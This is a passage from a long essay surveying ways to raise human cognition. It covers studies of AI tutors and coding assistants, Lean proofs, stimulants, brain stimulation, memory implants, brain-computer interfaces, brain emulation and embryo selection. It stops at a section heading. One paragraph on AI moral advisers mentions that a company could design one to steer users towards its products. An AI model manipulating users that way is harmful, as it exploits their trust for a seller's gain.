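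The second version seems to have avoided most of the harm, but the pupils who used it more than doubled their practice scores without doing detectably better in the exam. These results, from one subject over a single term, don't prove that a well-designed tutor works, though people often cite them as proof. Pupils who judged either tool by their practice scores would have badly overestimated how much it helped them learn.

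Professionals can have the same trouble. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar library of ready-made code for handling several jobs at once. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. That half scored on average 4.15 points lower out of 27 on a quiz taken afterwards without AI, and they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. This makes sense, because the median number of errors programmers ran into during the tasks was one with AI and three without it.

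Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted them by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
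| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The programmers in the third row spent the longest on the tasks and asked the assistant a lot of questions, yet they learned the least. The assistant was doing the diagnosis, which was the part that would have taught them something. The groups are tiny, though, and because the programmers chose their own methods, those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The session also took only about an hour, which is a short time to learn anything.

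Comparing people who have used an aid with people who haven't can be misleading, as *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers gave adults a series of fraction problems. Some of the adults had an AI assistant, which was removed without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of those three problems, and people who had worked alone solved 74 per cent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who got too few of the earlier problems right, and people who were bad at fractions could avoid exclusion by asking the AI. In a second experiment, with 585 people, they tested everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank, with AI users solving 71 per cent and the others 77 per cent, and the AI users were no longer significantly more likely to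 skip problems.

In that second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65 per cent of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. The hints may not explain this difference, because the people who asked for them may have been keener or better at fractions to begin with. That was probably true of the participants who had AI available and never used it, even though a short test beforehand found no significant difference. They solved 89 per cent of the final problems, while people who had no access to AI solved 77 per cent, and leaving the AI unused could not itself have taught them fractions.

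Adults are also unlikely to have lost the ability to do fractions in a quarter of an hour, so they probably got less practice than the others or were less willing to make an effort once the aid was gone. That would matter if it became a habit, but the experiment can't show whether it does.

### What happens over months and years

A series of steps takes years, and there is much less evidence about periods that long. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that millions of American students use. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. In supervised tests, their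 odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent, again relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise get 60 per cent right would therefore get about 53 per cent. In unsupervised tests, where students could use a chatbot, the odds rose by 85 per cent.

The contrast between supervised and unsupervised tests is hard to explain unless AI was involved. Still, Rismanchian and colleagues inferred chatbot use without observing it, and their estimate of the loss is imprecise. The odds could plausibly have fallen by anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent.

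Those students may never have learned the material, but experienced doctors already have skills they could lose. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out suspicious growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at examinations done without the system. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients before the system was introduced and in 22 per cent afterwards. If AI caused the fall, the doctors had lost some of their vigilance within months. But the doctors and patients were not assigned at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could have produced some of the difference. Liu and colleagues cite the study as an example of largely correlational evidence.

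Pooling the studies is less informative than it might be. Fan reports two meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies. One found a large average benefit from ChatGPT. The other, in mathematics education, found a moderate benefit and signs that disappointing results had gone unpublished. A high average may also reflect tests that students took with the tool still available. In a review of 56 studies, only 21 per cent had enough participants to detect the effects they tested for.

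The trials leave little doubt that AI helps people do better while they have it. Afterwards, their performance ranges from clearly worse to clearly better. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say how AI is affecting the skills of the population as a whole, because the studies that measure learning well are small, and the companies with records of millions of conversations don't know what their users have learned. That seems right, and it is a reason to distrust anyone who says that these aids are making people either stupid or cleverer.

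### A proof that checks and a proof that explains

In the trials, students could produce right answers without understanding them because they handed over the work. In mathematics, this can happen even to an expert who reads everything carefully. For example, the first odd numbers always add up to a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. One proof starts by supposing that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)². So if the pattern holds for one number, it holds for the next, and since it holds for 1, it holds for all of them.

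Anyone who knows a little algebra can check that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² and still feel that she doesn't know why. It helps to lay three tiles around two sides of a single tile, making a two-by-two square, and then five more around two sides of that, making a three-by-three square. Each new border needs two more tiles than the last, so the borders are the odd numbers. Someone who has seen this can also work out the sum of the even numbers. She starts with two tiles side by side, adds a border of four and then one of six, and gets rectangles of two by three and three by four. The first *n* even numbers therefore add up to *n* × (*n* + 1). The algebra proves the result for odd numbers with the same certainty as the tiles, but it probably wouldn't have given her the idea for even numbers.

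In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 machine-written mathematical manuscripts, many with formal proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or a machine writes out every step of an argument in Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the check succeeds, a mathematician who hasn't read the proof and doesn't trust whoever wrote it can still be almost certain that the conclusion follows. The check is much more reliable than a human referee's report.

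A mathematician who uses Lean, a program that checks proofs, still has to make sure that it has checked the right statement. In Lean, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another never gives a negative result, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that *n* − 5 is at least 0 for every natural number *n*, which is false in ordinary arithmetic when *n* is 3. A mathematician who knew this convention would notice the problem immediately. Such mismatches are harder to spot in a specialised field, where a single statement may depend on dozens of definitions, and finding them takes someone who understands what the theorem is supposed to say.

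Even if the statement is right, she may not know which steps contain the main idea and which are routine, whether the method would work on a similar problem, or why earlier attempts failed. A formal proof can run to thousands of lines, but a person can relate only about four variables at a time, so she needs a way to group the lines into a few ideas. She could ask an AI system to explain the proof, but Lean doesn't check explanations in English, so she would have to judge the explanation herself.

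Mathematicians faced a milder version of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries look different. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases. William Thurston, a leading geometer, later wrote that the controversy over the proof came from people wanting to understand it as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

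Formal proof can also help with understanding. In 2020 the German mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking one of his theorems in Lean, because he wasn't completely sure of a difficult part of the argument. Volunteers had checked that part within about six months. Scholze said afterwards that the work had shown him why the proof succeeded. The team had to spell out a lemma about convex shapes, and he realised that the key step was to turn an awkward problem about real numbers into a better-behaved one about whole numbers. He learned this by working through the details with the people writing the formal proof, and he probably wouldn't have learned it if he had just received a finished, machine-written proof, even though he would have been equally certain of the result.

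A mathematician can get that kind of insight from a machine-written proof only by studying it. Studying 722 manuscripts at one a week would take her almost 14 years. In the meantime she can safely build on the theorems without understanding their proofs, much as a patient can use a drug that has passed its trials without knowing how it works. So mathematics as a whole could advance quickly while each mathematician understood a smaller share of it. That isn't the same as improving anyone's mind, though Levy and others might call it normal progress for a culture.

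### What makes an aid teach its user

The results are easier to reconcile by looking at which parts of the work users still do themselves. An aid seems to help people learn when it takes over tasks they don't need to learn and leaves them the ones they do. Contractor and Reyes's students spent slightly less of their time writing and slightly more reading and searching, which was a useful shift because the tests covered the subject, not writing. Students who had AI draft the whole essay had better essays that day, but the advantage had gone a week later. They made up only 9 per cent of the AI users, perhaps seven people, so this result is only suggestive.

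How much people learn when they use an aid also depends on what they do with the time it saves. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same 35 minutes and told them that the goal was to learn. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as quickly as they could, and the students on ALEKS could stop when they had the answer. The same assistant could easily help learning in the first situation and harm it in the other two. If an employer gives staff a tool that halves the time a task takes, and then gives them twice as many tasks, they are unlikely to learn much from it.

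Making a tool less convenient isn't enough to improve its user's understanding. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who typed out the assistant's code by hand did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it. Fan describes a trial in which 329 students received AI feedback containing instructions on what to change, questions to prompt reflection, or both. Students who got only questions were the least likely to revise their work, and those who got both were the most likely. Questions alone may not help a beginner who doesn't know what is wrong with her essay.

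AI help seems to work well when the learner makes the attempt and the AI comments on it. In a trial with 968 people that Fan also reports, participants practised responding to others with empathy while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation, far more than Contractor and Reyes's students, but the comparison is only rough because the two trials measured very different things. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a structured learning system that produced larger immediate gains than a plain assistant. However, the designers tested their own system on small groups, and its lead over an AI set up to act as a teacher could be due to chance.

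What the user already knows probably matters too. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people on a competitive programming website. Those whose practice looked more reliant on AI improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among people who had qualified for elite contests. In a study that Contractor and Reyes mention, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. A senior lawyer can see what is good about a draft and learn from it. In *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025), An argues that people can safely hand over routine work but should still judge the results themselves. An's evidence comes from informally observing colleagues at one company, but the advice fits the trial results.

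*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found that complete beginners who had learned with an AI code generator later did about as well without it as beginners who had learned without one, both immediately and a week later. But *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 41 per cent of students who had used AI couldn't later recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4 per cent of those who hadn't. Forgetting a line of code matters little if a student remembers what it was for, but the group that had used AI also had a lower average score on the whole quiz, which included the recall question.

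If expertise helps people learn from an aid, the order in which they adopt aids could matter. A woman who learned statistics before she got an AI assistant might become a better statistician by using it. If she had the assistant from the beginning, she might never learn enough statistics to benefit from it like this, and she might not notice, because her results would look fine. Engelbart counted training, along with tools, as part of the system he wanted to improve, and these studies suggest that training is the part people are most likely to skip.

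The woman at the clinic could also consult an AI adviser when deciding on her next treatment. Erler and Müller describe two proposals for AI advisers on moral questions. One would take the values she stated, work out what they implied and recommend a course of action. The other would question her, as Socrates did, until she had thought the matter through. The first might give better answers, particularly if the decision involved more considerations than she could keep in mind. But she would be like the mathematician with a certificate and no proof, and would be unlikely to notice if the adviser had misread one of her values. The second would be slower and might leave her undecided, but she would understand her own reasons better at the end. She would be wise not to get either adviser from the clinic, since Erler and Müller warn that a company can design one to steer people towards whatever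 it sells.

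## How far drugs, stimulation and implants have raised adult cognition

Drugs, electrical stimulation and implants, unlike an AI adviser, act directly on the brain, and researchers have tested all three in adults. The most impressive results come from patients who regained an ability they had lost to illness or injury. A paralysed man who learns to steer a cursor as fast as his able-bodied neighbour has gained a great deal, but he is still within the normal human range, and his success doesn't show that the device would help the neighbour.

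### Drugs and the knapsack problem

Modafinil treats narcolepsy and methylphenidate, often sold as Ritalin, treats ADHD. Students and office workers also take them in the hope of thinking better. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared these two drugs or d-amphetamine with a placebo in people who had slept normally. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall and modafinil by 0.12, while d-amphetamine had no detectable effect.

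An improvement of 0.21 standard deviations would take someone from the middle of the population to just ahead of 58 per cent of it. The tests weren't IQ tests, but on an IQ scale methylphenidate's effect would equal about three points and modafinil's about two. Methylphenidate had larger effects on recall (0.43 standard deviations) and sustained attention (0.42). Most of the volunteers were in their twenties, took one dose and did the tests a few hours later, so these figures don't measure the effects of taking the drugs every working day for a year. Roberts and colleagues also left out 22 papers because they couldn't get the necessary numbers.

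Most laboratory tests of attention and memory are short and simple. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave people a harder task, the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms. One item weighs 6 kilograms and is worth $66, and two others each weigh 5 kilograms and are worth $50. The best choice is the two $50 items, which fit exactly and are worth $100 together. The obvious method, starting with the item worth most per kilogram, selects the $66 item and leaves no room for either of the others. With a dozen items, finding the best set takes patience and a system.

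Forty adults tried to pack the most valuable items that would fit in a bag, in four sessions at least a week apart. They took methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine or a placebo, a different one each time, without knowing which. On methylphenidate they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem, and almost as long on the easiest problems as they spent on the hardest ones after a placebo. They also moved more items in and out of the bag. They solved about half the problems with or without a drug, but the drugs slightly reduced the value they packed. Each move gained them less, and the first full bag they tried was more haphazard. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs made people more motivated but less systematic.

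The people who packed most efficiently on the placebo tended to do worse than average on each of the drugs, and the least efficient tended to do better than average. Luck alone might bring the best performers back towards the average in a later session, but it wouldn't push them below it. The sample was small, so I wouldn't rely on a complete reversal until someone repeats the experiment. *Pills or Push-Ups?* (2015), a review of enhancement methods, reports a milder version of the pattern, in which modafinil and methylphenidate both seem to help low performers more than high ones. A drug like that might bring people up to the normal range without raising anyone above it.

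Users often think the drugs work better than they do. *Enhancement stimulants* (2013) describes a placebo-controlled study of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, that found no effect on any of its many measures of memory, creativity and self-control. The volunteers still believed they had performed better on the drug.

This is a problem for gradualists, who advise trying a small step and seeing what happens. The woman at the clinic can learn from one dose how a drug feels, but not exactly how it improves thinking, which Roberts and colleagues say nobody knows. She most needs to know whether she thinks better on it, and feeling sharper is poor evidence of that. She would learn more from a blinded trial, though hardly anyone who takes these drugs runs one. Her doctor would supply identical capsules, half of them sugar, and she would score her own work for a month before finding out which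 days she had taken the drug.

### Electrical stimulation and learning

Scalp stimulation passes a weak current between electrodes on the head, which the user can remove at any time. In a 2025 trial, George Zacharopoulos, Roi Cohen Kadosh and colleagues scanned the brains of 72 adults to measure how closely the frontal region and the parietal region, further back, worked together in each person. They then trained the participants in mathematics for five days. Some received a randomly fluctuating current over the frontal region, others received it over the parietal region, and the rest wore the electrodes but received a sham treatment. People with a weak connection between the two regions usually learned to calculate less well, and frontal stimulation improved their learning but parietal stimulation did not.

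The experiment was careful, but its main result depends on dividing groups of about 24 people by their brain scans, and results of that kind often fail to replicate. As in the drug studies, the people who gained were those who started at a disadvantage.

In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, Teresa Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh (2013) taught people an invented set of number symbols while applying a steady current. Parietal stimulation helped them learn the symbols but made their use of them less automatic, and frontal stimulation had the opposite effects. If the researchers had run only one of the two tests, they could have reported that stimulating a given area was simply helpful or simply harmful.

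The wider record is poor. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of how a single session of steady current affects cognition in healthy people. They included every outcome that at least two independent groups had measured, and found no reliable effect on any of them. Critics replied that the analysis combined studies with different electrode positions and tasks. That is true, but the critics still need to say in advance which combinations will work. There is also a physical reason for doubt, since measurements in cadavers suggest that the scalp and skull divert about three-quarters of the current before it reaches the brain.

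A user could therefore know where her electrodes were but have very little idea what effect they would have. She might learn more from repeated sessions, but only if someone else sometimes switched the current off without telling her.

### A prosthesis for memory

Implanted electrodes stimulate the brain directly instead of through the skull, but almost everyone who has tried them for memory has epilepsy. Surgeons implant the electrodes to find where these patients' seizures start, and some patients agree to do memory experiments while the electrodes are in place.

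Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) used this opportunity to test a prosthesis for the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. Signals there pass from a region called CA3 to one called CA1. The researchers recorded both regions while each patient looked at pictures and later tried to pick them out from others. They then built a model that used the activity in CA3 to predict how CA1 would fire when the patient was going to remember the picture. Finally, they showed new pictures and stimulated CA1 with the predicted pattern. Short-term memory improved by 37 per cent, and recognition in a later test improved by 35 per cent. For a patient who usually got 50 pictures out of 100 right, a 37 per cent improvement would mean getting about 68 right.

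Other trials have had more mixed results. Brent Roeder, Hampson and colleagues (2024) gave 14 patients fixed patterns of stimulation meant to strengthen memory for a particular kind of picture, such as animals. Memory changed significantly in 22 per cent of the combinations of patient and category. Improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one, and nearly all of them occurred in patients with impaired memory who had stimulation on both sides of the brain. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) stimulated the side of the temporal lobe in 25 patients, but only when a computer predicted from their brain activity that they were about to forget a word. This raised recall by 15 per cent. Michael Kahana and colleagues (2023) used a similar system in eight people with brain injuries and raised recall by 19 per cent. Joshua Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and the neighbouring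 entorhinal region in 49 patients without adjusting the current to brain activity, and memory got worse.

So the timing and pattern of the current seem to matter a great deal, as we would expect if brains are finely balanced, as Yudkowsky argues. Nobody has shown that any of these systems improves a healthy memory, and Hampson's method might not, because his model was trained on moments when the patient's own brain was working well. It could make such moments more frequent, but it contains no information about how to make memory better than the patient's best.

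That limit makes the step easier to understand beforehand. Everyone knows what it is like to remember something clearly, and a patient who is losing her memory has little reason to doubt that remembering more clearly would be good by her present values. How the device works is less well understood, since the engineers can write down the pattern they send but can't say what it means.

### How an implant reads an intended movement

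A brain–computer interface picks up signals from the brain and turns them into commands. When a neuron fires, an electrode beside it registers a tiny electrical pulse. In the part of the cortex that controls movement, many neurons fire faster when a person tries to move in a particular direction, and they still do after an injury has cut the brain off from the muscles.

The user first tries to move his hand towards targets on a screen, so that the software can match his neurons' firing to known directions. Suppose one neuron fires 20 times a second when he is at rest, 30 times when he tries to move right and 10 times when he tries to move left. If it later fires 25 times, the software estimates that he wants to move right, but slowly. One neuron is unreliable, because it also fires at random and responds to other things, so the software combines signals from many neurons and updates its estimate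 many times a second. After a few minutes the user may stop thinking about his hand. According to Tesla Mag, a French fan site that summarises Neuralink's announcements, the company's users report that the cursor just goes where they want.

Speech implants decode attempted movements of the lips, tongue and jaw. The software estimates which sounds the user is trying to make, then works out the most likely words. Casey Harrell, a 47-year-old man with the paralysing disease ALS, had 256 electrodes implanted in 2023. Over nearly two years at home, he used them for more than 3,800 hours and produced close to 2 million words, at an average of 56 words a minute, according to UC Davis Health (2026). This is one of the best results in the field for someone whose speech is very hard to understand.

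### Fewer than 200 people

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, places fine threads of electrodes in the cortex and connects them to a wireless implant in the skull. In January 2026 the company announced on its updates page that it had 21 participants. According to Tesla Mag's summary of Neuralink's report that month, able-bodied people transmit 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, several participants had reached this range, and one had passed 10 within a week. (Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) says several participants exceeded the range, which seems to be an overstatement.) The company also says the device has caused no serious adverse events.

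In a test of this kind, the user repeatedly clicks on a target square in a grid. Picking the right square out of 900 conveys nearly 10 bits, so 10 bits per second is roughly one correct click a second. The score measures how well someone points, so a chess grandmaster and a beginner could get the same result.

In November 2026 Neuralink announced that American regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the company has worked with more than 30 participants and stresses that the implant remains experimental. Fewer than 200 people have ever had a brain-computer interface implanted, according to Peel, Bott and Cookson in the Financial Times (2026). Some of them had it for only a few days, during surgery for something else.

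Most of these devices only read brain activity. The implant of Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, sends cursor movements out and puts nothing into his brain, so the journalist Ashlee Vance is misleading when he writes in *The Merge*, a profile of Arbaugh, that he would have AI "fused right into his brain". Gordon and Seth (2024) argue in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* that implants meant for enhancement raise basic questions about who and what we are. Those questions will become pressing if devices start writing information into healthy brains. Neuralink hopes to restore some sight by stimulating the visual cortex, but Tesla Mag found no published date for a human trial.

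Merge Labs has the most openly ambitious plan. The company, which Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to found, launched in January 2026 with about $250 million to join biological and artificial intelligence. It proposed to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, without placing electrodes in brain tissue. At launch it described a research programme and gave no results from people. Ultrasound can follow activity across large areas of the brain by tracking blood flow, but blood flow lags behind the neurons by a second or more, so the company will need the molecules to get much faster signals.

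Arbaugh understood what mattered to him about his implant fairly well, although he had never heard of Neuralink until a friend rang him about the trial. Vance reports that his main fear was how his mother would suffer if something went wrong. He had used his hands until an accident eight years earlier, so he knew what playing a video game was like and how much he wanted to do it again. He also knew that the first implant would be the worst one the company ever made. He couldn't have predicted that most of its threads would pull out of place, leaving about 15 per cent of the electrodes working, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. A healthy buyer would not be regaining a lost ability, so she would have to guess what the device was worth to her.

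### Ten bits per second

In 2024, Musk said he expected much faster links, at 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). Later that year, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in *The unbearable slowness of being* that such a link would have almost nothing to carry, because people think and act at about 10 bits per second.

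A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits can identify one of 1,024 possibilities. Zheng and Meister's simplest example is a fast typist who types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. Although a keyboard has far more than two keys, English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The same calculation gives rough figures for implants.

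| | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing with attempted finger movements | 22 | 1.8 |
| Fastest typing in Neuralink's report | 40 | 3.3 |
| Harrell's speech implant | 56 | 4.7 |
| Conversation, Neuralink's target | 140 | 11.7 |

The first row comes from Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, which describes the faster of two participants in a trial. Every speed in the table except the target is well below a good typist's.

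Zheng and Meister found that people take in information slowly even in tasks that require no movement. Before a champion solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded, he studies it for about five and a half seconds. The cube has some 4 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying the one in front of him takes 65 bits. He therefore takes in about 12 bits per second, although his eyes receive something like a billion and his hands are still. This is evidence against the explanation given by Social Capital, an investment firm, which attributes the figure to slow fingers and tongues and compares the brain to someone with a fibre-optic connection who can answer only through a dial-up modem. If the limit lies in the thinking, faster output from the brain won't remove it. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could use a telephone instead of surgery.

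The cursor records fit their estimate so far. In 2017 the best of three volunteers at Stanford reached 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Arbaugh later reached 9.51, and in October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32. Progress was rapid up to about the speed of a mouse and has been slow since. The test itself could also explain the slowdown, because nobody can click on a target before seeing where it is.

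Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski (2025) replied that the brain processes far more than 10 bits per second. The estimate leaves out work done without deliberation, such as the continual fine adjustments a person makes to dozens of muscles when walking over rough ground. They are right, so the figure describes deliberate choices rather than the brain as a whole. Their point is useful for designing a robotic leg, but less useful for communicating thoughts to a computer.

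The company Paradromics claims in *Think Fast* that its implant carries over 200 bits per second. In the test, sheep listened to sequences of tones while software identified the tones from their brain activity. The result shows that electrodes can carry more than 10 bits per second when the information comes from the senses. It doesn't contradict Zheng and Meister, because the sheep weren't choosing anything.

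I think a better reply is that 10 bits can select a great deal. Ashby's secretary found one plumber among 50,000 with 15.6 bits, which would take about a second and a half at this rate. If an AI system offered a person a thousand complete drafts, arranged so that she could find her way among them, she could select a whole page with 10 bits, or one second's worth of choice. The rate limits how quickly she can decide, but good tools can let her do more with each decision. Those tools can work through a keyboard, so they don't require an implant. This argument doesn't apply to a device that changes how she thinks, as the memory prosthesis tries to do, rather than reporting what she thinks.

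Healthy adults can already do anything that current implants that read brain activity would let them do, and they can do it faster with their hands and voices, without skull surgery.

### Why thoughts are harder to decode than movements

An implant that sent ideas without words would be harder to build than one that decodes movement or speech. When engineers train software to decode movement, they know what the user is trying to do because they have told him, for example, to try to move left. Movements also vary in only a few ways, and English has only about 40 speech sounds. Nobody has a list of possible thoughts or can ask a person to think exactly the same one 200 times. A thought about a friend's illness may also involve memory, emotion and language at once, in brain regions far from any one patch of electrodes.

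Researchers have come closest with silent speech, though what they decoded was still words formed as if for speaking. Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025) worked with four paralysed people who had electrodes in the motor cortex. When participants imagined saying a sentence, their neurons produced a weaker version of the pattern for attempted speech, and software identified the imagined words with up to 74 per cent accuracy. The software also picked up some numbers while participants silently counted shapes, although nobody had asked them to communicate the count. The team tested a safeguard that kept the decoder off until the user thought of a password.

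Jerry Tang and colleagues (2023) used a brain scanner to decode meaning more directly. They scanned three people for 16 hours each as they listened to stories, then used a language model to propose sentences whose predicted brain activity matched the scans. The output often captured the gist but got the details wrong, and a decoder trained on one person was nearly useless on another. Non-surgical methods have improved since, but mostly by going back to decoding movement. Meta trained its Brain2Qwerty v2 system on about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers, who each spent 10 hours typing in a machine that measures the brain's magnetic fields.

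When the signal is unclear, language models fill the gap with what people usually say, which makes these decoders look better. This helps a lot with a request for a glass of water, but it is a problem for anyone trying to share a new idea. If a mathematician has a thought that nobody has had before, the most likely sentence is the wrong one, and she may not be able to check the output if she hasn't yet found words for the thought herself.

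### Copying a whole brain

Whole brain emulation would replace the brain with a detailed simulation of it. Its supporters think it could lead further than any other step, because engineers could run the mind faster, inspect every part and test changes on copies. Chalmers's gradual replacement of neurons would also need it.

An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring, measurements of what the neurons do, and a model that combines the two. The maps have improved fastest.

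| Animal | Neurons in its nervous system or brain | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Nearly all, in 1986 |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | A whole adult brain, in 2024 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, in 2025 |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, in 2024 |

The mouse project, MICrONS, recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the animal watched films, then traced about 500 million connections in the same tissue. A human brain is more than a million times as large as that sample.

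Biologists have had a map of the roundworm's wiring for 40 years, but it hasn't been enough for anyone to build a simulation that does everything the worm does. Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues (2023) stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and watched which others responded. The results differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also signal by releasing chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch.

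Flies have given better results than one might expect from this. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a very simple model from the fly's wiring, and it correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar and set off feeding. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a similar model to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed, although separate software handled the details of moving the legs. This is progress towards explaining particular reflexes, but nobody has tested whether the model has the memories or habits of the fly whose brain the scientists sliced up.

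Tsvi, who surveyed methods of raising human intelligence for the forum LessWrong, thinks the biggest gap is in understanding slower neural processes. Scientists know quite a lot about what happens in a neuron within a second, but little about the processes that take longer than about five seconds, and thinking depends on those. He also expects engineers to fill in unknown details with whatever makes the simulation work, which could alter its values. This is opinion, not measurement, but it identifies a real weakness in the plan, because Chalmers assumed that each part would be an exact duplicate, and a part that engineers have adjusted until the whole seems to run well isn't one.

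Replacing brain tissue with new living tissue would avoid the need for simulation, but the new tissue would still have to be wired correctly. A commenter on Tsvi's survey who had spent several years researching the subject warned that the new connections adult brains grow after an injury sometimes make things worse, and that misconnected neurons do more harm than missing ones.

A person offered an emulation of her brain could know more about how it works than anyone knows about how modafinil works, because every part of it could be inspected. She could predict what it would think and do only to the extent that it matched her, and her friends could test the match by talking to it. Judging by her present values, she might well want the promised benefits. But she could not test whether being the emulation would feel like anything, and unlike Arbaugh, she would have no earlier experience to go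 by.

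## How far genetic selection and editing could raise intelligence

Nobody knows how to design a cleverer brain, but geneticists can look for the differences in DNA that tend to go with high intelligence. Methods based on those differences could raise intelligence without anyone understanding how the genes affect it. The simplest method, embryo selection, doesn't alter anyone's genes. A couple makes several embryos by IVF, in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory. The clinic then tests the embryos' DNA and implants the one with the highest predicted intelligence.

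### The best of ten embryos

The forecast is a polygenic score. Researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people to estimate how much each of many genetic variants raises or lowers intelligence. Each variant has a very small effect, and an embryo's score is the sum of these effects across its genome. For example, two copies of a variant worth 0.1 IQ points per copy and one copy of a variant worth 0.05 add 0.25 points to the score.

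Embryos from the same couple get different scores because each egg and each sperm carries a random half of a parent's DNA. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed that the differences in intelligence due to this lottery have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half the spread of IQ in the whole population. The average gain from implanting the top-scoring embryo instead of a random one is then

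expected gain = E(*n*) × 7.5 × accuracy

E(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It measures how far the best of *n* embryos usually exceeds the average. Accuracy is the correlation between the embryos' scores and their real genetic differences in intelligence. It is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. For ten embryos and a perfect score, the gain is 1.54 × 7.5 × 1, or about 11.5 points. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), Shulman and Bostrom got the same figure by simulating ten million couples.

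Real scores are much less accurate. The last column of the table uses an accuracy of 0.32, which means the score captures about a tenth of the genetic variance among siblings.

| Embryos | E(*n*) | Gain with a perfect score | Gain at an accuracy of 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 7.8 |

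Choosing from more embryos soon stops adding much to the expected gain in intelligence. Going from 10 embryos to 100 adds no more than going from 2 to 10. A more accurate genetic score helps more. Choosing between two embryos using a perfectly accurate score would raise intelligence more than choosing among ten using the weak score.

The formula also assumes that the best embryo becomes a baby, which it often doesn't. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, estimated that using the best score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos could gain about 3 points. After it allowed for the number of eggs doctors collect, and for embryos lost to abnormalities, freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage, the expected gain fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points in two groups of real IVF patients.

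### What companies claim

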